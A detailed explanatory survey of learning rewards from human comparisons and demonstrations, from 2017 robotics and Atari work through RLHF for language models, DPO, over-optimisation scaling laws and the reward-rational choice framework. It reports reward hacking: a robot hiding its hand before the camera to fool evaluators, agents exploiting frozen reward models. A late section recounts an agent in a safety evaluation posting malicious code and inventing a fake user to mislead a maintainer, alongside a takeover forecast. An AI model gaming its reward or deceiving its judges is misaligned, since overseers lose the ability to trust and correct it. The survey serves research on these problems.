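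The reward model had learned only part of the goal. An untrained agent presumably misses the ball much more often than it wins a point, so early clips contain much more evidence that missing is bad than that scoring is good. As the agent improved, it reached situations that hardly appeared in those clips, so the reward model had little basis for its predictions there. Like the boat in the lagoon, the agent maximised an incomplete reward. If people keep comparing clips during training, they see the rallies and can prefer clips in which the agent scores. This corrects the reward model only if the problem appears during training and they can recognise it.

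Choosing questions by disagreement had a much weaker effect, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues call their measure crude and suggest the system should instead estimate how much each answer would improve its later decisions, as APRIL did.

The researchers also found that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons than clips to get the same results on the robotics tasks. The model learned more from each comparison when clips were longer, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips their answering time rose roughly in proportion to length. The researchers chose about the shortest length for which this was true.

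In another test, the program gave each clip's true total reward instead of comparing clips, and the model learned to predict that number. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the researchers had limited the size of each reward, neither approach was consistently better. The researchers had chosen comparisons mainly because they found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. This test doesn't measure that advantage, since a program supplied the scores, but it shows that comparisons can be easier to learn from even when the scores are perfect.

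### What the method assumes about people

The loss treats an answer as evidence about everything that happened in a clip, so people need to see whatever matters. The original robotics rewards included a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints, but the researchers removed it because torques are invisible in a video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a more serious case, in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object. It instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Without the lines, more answers from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the reward model's error.

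The method also assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward, without discounting later rewards or considering the situation it started in. Suppose one racing clip starts on an open road and the car overtakes three others, while another starts in a skid and the driver recovers skilfully and overtakes one. The first has the higher total, but someone judging the driving might prefer the second. The contractors' instructions discouraged such judgements by telling them to consider only what happened in the clip. Some later researchers replaced summed reward with regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one.

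Finally, the method assumes that people's errors are random. The Boltzmann rule accounts for uncertainty about close comparisons, and the 10% allowance accounts for slips. With enough answers, these errors average out. But the evaluators of the grasping robot kept making the same mistake because they all saw the same misleading picture. Averaging doesn't remove such an error, and an ensemble can't detect it because all of its models learn from the same answers.

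### Asking the most informative question

In the same year, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, also learned from comparisons, but they put far more effort into each question. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the model in detail. The reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, w·φ(ξ), and the Boltzmann rule gives P(A | w), the probability that a person with weights w prefers trajectory A to trajectory B. When the robot updates its posterior, an answer of A removes a share 1 − P(A | w) of the probability of that w. The method looks for the pair of trajectories that maximises

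min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] )

where E is the average over the current posterior. This is the amount of probability, or *volume*, that the question is sure to remove whichever answer the person gives.

Suppose four sets of weights are equally likely and people never make errors. On one question, two sets favour A and two favour B, so either answer removes half of the volume. On another, three sets favour A and one favours B, so the answer A removes only a quarter. The method therefore asks the first question.

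The 2017 deep learning system selects questions from clips the agent has already produced. Sadigh and colleagues construct both trajectories from scratch, including the movements of other cars, to make the question as informative as possible. In a driving simulation, their method converged on the intended reward faster than methods that didn't actively choose or construct their questions. They also tested it with real people. The calculation is slow, so the person has to wait for each new question. Bıyık and Sadigh addressed this by generating several different questions at a time, which requires more questions in total but less waiting.

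Removing volume was a flawed aim. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with two identical trajectories also scores the maximum. Each answer then has a probability of ½ whatever the weights, so either answer appears to remove half of the volume, but it actually reduces every probability equally and the robot learns nothing. The method had worked in practice because the search usually stopped at some other question first, though it did still produce questions with nearly identical options. For example, a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, might ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

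Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the *information gain*, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's:

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

Here H is entropy, measured in bits. In the example with four sets of weights, the even split has an information gain of 1 − 0 = 1 bit, because the robot can't predict the answer but the person is certain of it. For identical trajectories, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. The disagreement measure of Christiano and colleagues is also zero for identical clips, because every model in the ensemble gives them a probability of ½.

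In a user study, 15 people answered questions in two simulations and 12 did so with a real robot. Each answered 15 questions of each kind in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in both simulations they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The method also stops asking questions once even the best one would not provide enough information to justify asking it. All of this depends on the Boltzmann rule describing well enough which questions people find hard.

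### One best guess or many candidates

After the person has answered, Sadigh's robot keeps a posterior distribution over the weights, while Christiano's agent maximises a single estimate, the average of the three reward models.

Using a single estimate of the reward made it possible to learn from the pixels of a video game. Computing a posterior over a few weights is manageable if someone has already chosen the features, but nobody could do it exactly for all the parameters of a neural network. A single reward also works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. As Ramachandran and Amir noted, once learning is finished, the average of the posterior is enough to choose the policy with the highest expected reward. An average of three networks is a rough substitute that takes little computation. When thousands of answers cost $36, there is also less reason to use computing time to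 find the perfect question.

A posterior is more valuable when answers are scarce. The owner of a household robot may be willing to answer 15 questions but not 5,500, so the robot has to choose its questions well and decide when to stop. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) adds that choosing questions actively can improve safety, because errors in a learned reward can lead to highly undesirable behaviour and well-chosen questions direct people's attention to the parts of the reward that are still unclear.

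The posterior can also make the machine more careful in its actions. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. But their agent treats its current reward estimate as the truth when it acts, and uses the disagreement between its reward models only to choose questions. It therefore lacks the incentive that led the robot in the off-switch game to wait for a human decision. The Pong agent likewise had no reason to act cautiously, even though its reward model had learned little about scoring. Keeping several candidate rewards might have helped, if at least one of them gave scoring a high value.

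That condition can easily fail when the candidates are all weighted sums of a few features. Mindermann and colleagues found that a posterior can become narrow even though the true reward is not among the candidates. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of a posterior without restricting the reward to a weighted sum. A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to whole functions, usually on the assumption that similar inputs have similar values, so it can represent curved relationships. For example, a driver may dislike going either too slowly or too fast, which no single weight on speed can express. Someone still has to choose the features that describe each trajectory, whereas Christiano's reward model for Atari received only the screen images.

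## Demonstrations and comparisons together (2018 to 2022)

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons. Christiano's agents began by acting at random, so the first clips that people compared showed almost no good play. In a game that requires a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may never reach anything that a person could prefer. Demonstrations get the agent past this problem from the start, but an agent that only imitates can't do much better than its demonstrator. Combining the two methods was also meant to save human time. An annotator makes about 750 comparisons an hour, each providing only about one bit of information, whereas all the demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes to record.

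### Nine Atari games

The agent first copied the recorded play of an expert games tester. It then trained on comparisons of clips from its own play, as in the 2017 method. In some runs, the system also created comparisons without human labelling, by pairing the agent's early clips with clips from the demonstrations and labelling the demonstration as better.

The longest runs used 6,800 comparisons, not counting the automatic ones. In most runs, a program with access to the game score made these comparisons. The table shows the average scores from those runs next to the scores of an agent that had the same demonstrations and the real game score as its reward.

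| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
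| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons outperformed those trained by imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, where adding comparisons helped only if the system also used the automatic labels. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations performed better after about 1,100 comparisons than agents without them did after 6,800. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert drove worse than the agents. The agents outscored the demonstrator in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, although the paper describes their performance as superhuman only in Enduro and Pong. They scored below the demonstrator in the other six games.

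When contractors replaced the program, results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died. The game has no such penalty, and the agent became passive. Contractors also gave the wrong answer 5–10% of the time, which mattered most in that game.

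### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the comparisons stop. They froze the reward model from a successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes. The reward models were fairly accurate over long stretches of play but less accurate about exactly when a reward was due, and an agent can exploit badly timed rewards.

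Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when they froze it. New comparisons during training could correct the problem, as with the endless rallies in Pong. But the annotator in the Ibarz experiments was usually a program that knew the true score, so it always recognised an exploit, which a person might not.

### From clips to text

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, but researchers apply the method by treating the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. People then compare answers instead of clips. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters. Contractors chose the best of four texts in each comparison.

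In two of the tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, cheerfully in one and with vivid physical description in the other. After training on 5,000 human choices per task, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

The other tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 labels for each. People preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. These figures are misleading, because the models had mostly learned to copy. They took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news, though they skipped greetings and other preamble. A baseline that copied the first three sentences beat them in 55% of comparisons for Reddit and 60% for news.

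The written instructions told contractors to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Copying is also quick to check, so contractors who looked mainly for it could work faster. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the contractors had been judging something other than the quality the researchers intended.

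They also trained a model on demonstrations first and comparisons second, as in the Atari games. On the two summarization datasets, this model copied whole sentences only 6% and 30% of the time, so the demonstrations did change the form of the summaries. But only 11 of 30 summaries were accurate on the first dataset and 20 of 30 on the second, and contractors preferred the model that mostly copied in 80% and 74% of comparisons.

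### The penalty for drifting

Ziegler and colleagues did not train the model on the predicted reward alone. When they tried that with a reward for cheerful text, it wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − κ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 2.3κ for an answer that training has made ten times more likely, and zero for one whose probability has not changed. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's own answers is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), which measures how far the model differs from the starting model.

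The policy that maximises this reward is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / κ)

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with each answer also weighted by its initial probability. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reward model badly overrates the last one.

| Answer | Starting probability | Score | With κ = 2 | With κ = 1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair summary | 60% | 1 | 44% | 19% | 0% |
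| Better summary | 39% | 2 | 47% | 34% | 0% |
| Meaningless text | 1% | 6 | 9% | 47% | 100% |

The penalty protects against errors in the reward model, such as a high score for meaningless text. The reward model is trained mostly on comparisons between answers that the starting model tends to write, so its scores are least reliable for text that the starting model would rarely produce. Training only for a high score will exploit these errors. But the penalty also applies to good text that the starting model would rarely produce, so it would suppress the third answer just as strongly if that answer were a brilliant summary.

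The penalty also keeps the answers varied. In the book tasks it was part of the specification, because contractors judged mood or description and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Better labels for summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts and changed how they worked with labellers. They sent comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made quality easier to check. Labellers went through paid training, got regular feedback and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

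The models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The researchers then collected 64,832 comparisons, trained reward models on them and trained the summarisers against those reward models with the KL penalty. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and those of a model ten times its size, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for their greater length. Labellers gave that model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written ones.

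Training on comparisons therefore led the models to write better summaries than the demonstrations. However, ordinary Reddit users had written those demonstrations, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to test whether the same effort spent on high-quality demonstrations would have worked as well. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labour, far more than had been required for an Atari game.

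The researchers also trained several summarisers against an earlier reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's ratings fell further below the reward model's predictions, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The most heavily optimised summaries, at a KL of 250, were long and peculiar, though they still gave the rough gist of the post. The final models had a KL of 14 and 18. For comparison, drawing 64 summaries from a model and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a KL of log 64 − 63/64 ≈ 3.2.

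### Measuring over-optimisation

Asking people to judge every stage of many training runs would be slow and expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) instead uses a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels comparisons, and the researchers use those labels to train a second reward model, the proxy. They then train a policy against the proxy and can track both models' scores as the policy moves away from its initial behavior.

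With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, for example, the gold score peaks at 2.2 when the KL is about 55. It has already reached 1.4 at a KL of 4, and by a KL of about 400 the whole gain has disappeared. Most of the benefit thus comes early, and the proxy score gives no warning of the peak.

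At any given KL distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. In this setting, a penalised run had no advantage over an unpenalised one that stopped at the same distance, though the penalty is useful for limiting that distance.

Larger policies gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This experiment does not support the expectation of Amodei and colleagues that more capable agents would find more loopholes. But it varied only policy size, and the gold model was itself a neural network, whose scores may be surprising less often than a person's preferences.

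Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies that effect and how much over-optimisation limits the performance a policy can achieve. Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

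### InstructGPT's three stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, most of them also written by contractors.
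2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.
3. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning raised its score from the reward model, with the KL penalty. Nobody labelled these answers.

The third stage made the model worse at some standard language tests. The researchers reduced this decline by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, in which it predicts the next token of ordinary text. This worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

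Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Part of this lead came from GPT-3's lack of training in following instructions, and the figure fell to 71% when the researchers first gave GPT-3 some examples to follow. A model trained only to imitate demonstrations beat GPT-3 with examples, and training on comparisons improved the results further. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest version of InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation needed to train GPT-3.

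The judges came from the same group that had supplied the training data, so the model might have learned their tastes. That explanation is less likely because contractors who had supplied none of the data preferred InstructGPT about as often. Most of the test prompts came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, but judges also preferred InstructGPT on prompts that people had written for GPT-3. The model showed no improvement on tests of social bias. When told to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better.

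### What each stage specifies

The demonstrations mainly set the form of an answer. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 replied with more requests for stories. GPT-3 had learned to predict text rather than to answer, and a list of requests is a plausible continuation of the prompt.

Imitation also trains a model to copy details that don't affect whether an answer is correct. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation, and the model needs to produce only one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove that the usual training, which maximises the probability of the demonstrated answers, can fail when the rule for what counts as correct is simple but the demonstrators' habits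 are not. They give another method, related to Syed and Schapire's, that searches for the rule instead of copying the habits. The number of demonstrations it needs doesn't depend on how many correct answers there are. Foster and colleagues' favourable result for imitation requires the demonstrator to belong to a limited set of policies, which Joshi and colleagues argue is a stronger assumption than their own.

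Labellers rank answers that already have the right form, but the written instructions largely determine what counts as better. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers six criteria, roughly in order of weight, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style.

An accident in 2019 showed how much such instructions matter. Ziegler and colleagues had told contractors to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and that one line became one of the strongest features of the learned reward. A bug then reversed the sign of the reward, and overnight the model came to write only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The bug also reversed the penalty in a way that kept the language natural.

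Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT learned to hedge even on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers also told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data. They reversed this order for the final evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model had been trained on priorities they did not hold.

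Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to a particular group. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases, and OpenAI's customers decided what the prompts were about. Usually only one contractor labelled each comparison, so the data could not show where people disagreed.

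### Optimising preferences directly

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = κ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Putting the rest into the two-option Boltzmann rule gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂:

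P(y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))), where ℓᵢ = log( π(yᵢ | x) / π₀(yᵢ | x) )

Training adjusts the language model itself until these probabilities fit the human choices. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ is log 4, and with κ = 1 the formula gives an 80% chance of the observed choice. The method doesn't need reinforcement learning, and the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

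Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues studied DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4 as the judge. As the trained models drifted from their starting point, their win rate in comparisons rose and then fell, and the formula from 2022 fitted the curve well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so, like the frozen reward model in the Atari games, it gets no new comparisons that could correct an exploit.

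### AI judges and automatic checks

A language model can also take the labeller's place. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), the researchers show a model a conversation and two possible replies, and ask which reply better fits a single written principle. They tell it to consider nothing else and to answer only "A" or "B". They can then train a reward model on the answers in the usual way. Anthropic had introduced a well-known version of this approach, constitutional AI, in 2022, in which an AI judge compared answers for harmlessness under a list of principles, while people still compared them for helpfulness.

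Written principles guide an AI judge as labelling instructions had guided human labellers, but their role is more visible. They are easy to publish and revise, and the judge can apply them to any number of answers at little cost. However, the judge has to interpret them, and it may have consistent biases, such as rating longer answers more highly.

For some tasks, a program can check the result by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests, then give a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says in its 2025 report on the R1 model that it used such checks for reasoning tasks, and avoided a neural reward model there partly because of the risk of reward hacking. For general requests, it still used reward models meant to capture human preferences, because no program can check whether advice is tactful or a story is good. Automatic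 checks are also written rewards, so they can have loopholes like the one in the boat race.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper on comparing clips and all three of the OpenAI papers on language models. In November 2026, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), by "takeover" Christiano meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them.

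Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, credits Christiano and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton jointly with the argument that training on human ratings is a temporary "band-aid", because it rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping people. As systems become more capable, they learn to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then created a fake user to persuade the code's human maintainer that the request was reasonable.

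The incident shows an agent trying to mislead a person who was judging its work, which is more serious than the accidental illusion of the grasping robot. One incident can't establish the three-year forecast, which is Christiano's own judgement. It also doesn't show that training on human ratings was the cause, since an agent rewarded only by automatic checks would also have a reason to deceive someone who stood in its way. If attempts to mislead the judge succeed during training, the comparisons will reward them. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had already listed tasks that people can't easily evaluate as a problem for future work, and suggested training AI systems to help people judge.

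## The methods compared in one model of human choice

InstructGPT learned first from demonstrations and then from comparisons, with a different loss for each. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues proposed that these two signals, and most others researchers had tried, have the same form. In each case, a person picks one option from a set and tends to pick options that stand for robot behaviour she likes. If a robot knows the set and what each option stands for, it can learn from a person pushing it or pressing its off switch in the same way as from a comparison. Jeon and colleagues call any such signal a *reward-rational choice*.

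### Options and groundings

The model needs a choice set C, which contains the person's options, and a *grounding function* ψ. The choice set is explicit when someone compares two clips, but implicit when she gives a demonstration, where it contains every trajectory she could have shown. The grounding function maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The model needs this mapping because a reward function scores only the robot's behaviour, so it can't score a button press or a sentence directly.

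Let r̄(c) be the average reward of the trajectories that ψ assigns to option c. The probability that a person with reward function r picks c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β × r̄(c)) / Σ exp(β × r̄(c′))

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. This is the Boltzmann rule once more, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior over rewards. The table shows how five signals fit.

| Signal | Choice set | What each option maps to |
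|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Proxy reward | Every reward the designer could have written | The robot's behaviour under that reward in the training environment |
| Praise or criticism | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did; −1: what the person expected it to do |
| Switching off | Press the switch or do nothing | Press: the trajectory so far, then standing still; nothing: the robot's planned trajectory |

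Pushes and instructions also fit the model. When a person pushes a robot arm, her options are all the pushes she could have given, and each one maps to the arm's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position. An instruction maps to all the trajectories that obey it, each equally likely. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said "Stay still", which is also in the choice set.

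### Three rewards and a rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the signals with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. In a smaller version that is simple enough to work through by hand, the robot can cross the rug to the goal, go around the rug to the goal, or stay put. Three reward functions are equally likely beforehand, and β is 1.

| Candidate reward | Across | Around | Stay put |
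|---|---|---|---|
| H1: goal +2, rug −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| H2: goal +2, rug 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| H3: goal 0, rug −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the person says she prefers "around" to "across". Under H1 and H3, "around" is better by 2, so she gives this answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. Under H2, the paths are equally good, so the probability is 0.5. Dividing the three probabilities by their sum, 2.26, gives posterior probabilities of 0.39 for H1, 0.22 for H2 and 0.39 for H3.

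If she demonstrates "around" instead, she has chosen it over both other paths. The probability of this is e²/(e² + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.79 under H1. It is 0.47 under both H2, where going across is just as good, and H3, where staying put is just as good.

Now suppose she is a designer working with a room that has no rug. She can reward either reaching the goal or staying put, and she chooses to reward reaching the goal. The resulting behaviour is better than the alternative by 2 under H1 and H2, and no better under H3.

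| Evidence | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers "around" to "across" | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Demonstrates "around" | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Writes a goal-seeking reward for a room without a rug | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Switches the robot off as it is about to cross the rug | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The comparison is evidence that the rug is bad, but it is not evidence about the goal's value, because both paths end at the goal. The proxy reward is evidence about the goal but not about the rug, because the training room had no rug, just as Alice's map had no lava. The demonstration is evidence about both, and it is the only one of the three signals that makes H1 more probable than any other reward. If the person's choices are independent given her reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities. Combining the comparison and the proxy reward this way gives 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27, almost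 the same as the demonstration alone.

Switching the robot off gives a less welcome result. The switch saves the rug but also gives up the goal, so a person with H1 would be indifferent between pressing it and letting the robot continue. A person with H3, for whom the goal is worthless, loses nothing by pressing it, so the robot leans towards H3. Pressing the switch shows that the robot's plan was worse than stopping, but not what the robot should have done instead.

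The inference also depends on what else the person could have done. If all three options belong to one choice set, and she switches the robot off when she could have pushed it onto the path around the rug, the probability of H3 rises to 73%. Jeon and colleagues call the decision between types of feedback a *meta-choice*. They model the person as choosing the type first and then an option within it. In their simulation, where a person could correct a robot near lava or switch it off, the robot learned more when it took the meta-choice into account. But when the simulated person picked the type at random, a robot that assumed she had picked it carefully formed badly mistaken beliefs.

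### Evidence already in the room

The state of a home is evidence of its owner's preferences, even before anyone gives a robot feedback. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that Alice sends to a door without mentioning the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and most ways of doing so would have broken the vase. It is still intact, so she was probably taking care to avoid it.

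The robot sees only the present state s₀, so it adds up the probabilities of every past that could have produced it:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(ξ | w), over all trajectories ξ that end in s₀

The causal-entropy model of 2010 gives the probability of each possible past. Suppose that crossing the rug leaves a stain, and that the owner has walked to the goal ten times, choosing between "across" and "around" each time. If the rug is clean, she went around it all ten times, which has probability 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28 under H1 and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 under H2. The clean rug therefore multiplies the odds of H1 over H2 by almost 300, even though the robot saw none of the walks.

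Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, adding the inferred reward to the one Alice had specified. The robot went around the vase. In a room with a moving toy train, it avoided stepping on the train and gave no weight to the train's position. A robot using a rival method, which penalised any change to the room, immediately broke the train to keep it where it was. In another world, the robot was given no task but saw two apples in a basket near some trees, and it harvested more apples. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether robots should take such initiative, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

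When the robot knew where Alice had started, the method failed if the vase stood far from any route she would have taken. Her walks could not have broken the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When the robot considered every possible starting point, some of her possible routes passed the vase, so the robot avoided it. The robot also needs to know roughly how long Alice has been acting. If it thinks she took 100 steps to collect two apples, it concludes that she doesn't care much about apples.

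These experiments relied on known transition probabilities and hand-written features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the features with learned ones and trained neural networks to simulate backwards from the observed state. Given a single snapshot of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, including its joint speeds, the program learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. The results on standard tasks were mixed. With one snapshot of the cheetah running backwards, the method scored 5,730, while a much simpler method that rewarded any resemblance to the snapshot scored 12,443. On balancing a pole, the full method scored 303 out of 1,000 and the simpler method scored 6.

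A state can also mislead about what a person wants. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The method also assumes that a single person produced the state, but most real rooms result from the actions of several people who interfered with each other.

### Signals that do not quite fit

Jeon and colleagues had to change the original models of three signals, including the off switch and the state of the world, to fit them into their framework. The change to the off-switch game was small: the robot originally proposed a single action, and they extended this to a longer plan that the person can interrupt at any point. For the state of the world, they replaced the calculation itself. In their version, the person chooses among possible present states, and each state maps to all the pasts that lead to it, with equal probability. The formula averages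 the rewards of those pasts, whereas Shah and colleagues add up the pasts' probabilities.

The two versions give different answers if the robot in the three-path example finds the rug clean after one outing. The owner either went around the rug or stayed put. Under H2 she likes both routes to the goal equally and sometimes stays put, so the original model gives a clean rug a probability of 0.53. The remodelled version averages the rewards for going around and staying put, which gives 1, and compares this with 2 for the path that leaves a stain. This lowers the probability of a clean rug to 0.27 and the posterior for H2 from 23% to 14%. The original calculation seems better here, because a person who wants to reach the goal goes around more often than she stays put.

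Praise also needed a new model. TAMER's model predicts the press itself, while Jeon and colleagues treat a press as a comparison between what the robot did and what the trainer expected, because MacGlashan and colleagues had found that people adjust their feedback to the learner. In the rug example, praise for going around is evidence against H2 if the trainer expected the robot to cross the rug, and evidence against H3 if she expected it to stay put. But the robot cannot observe her expectation. If it does exactly what she expects, praise and criticism map to the same path, so neither is informative. In the dog experiment, however, people criticised the detour that the dog always took. The model can explain this only if "expected" means what the trainer thinks the dog should do, rather than what she predicts it will do.

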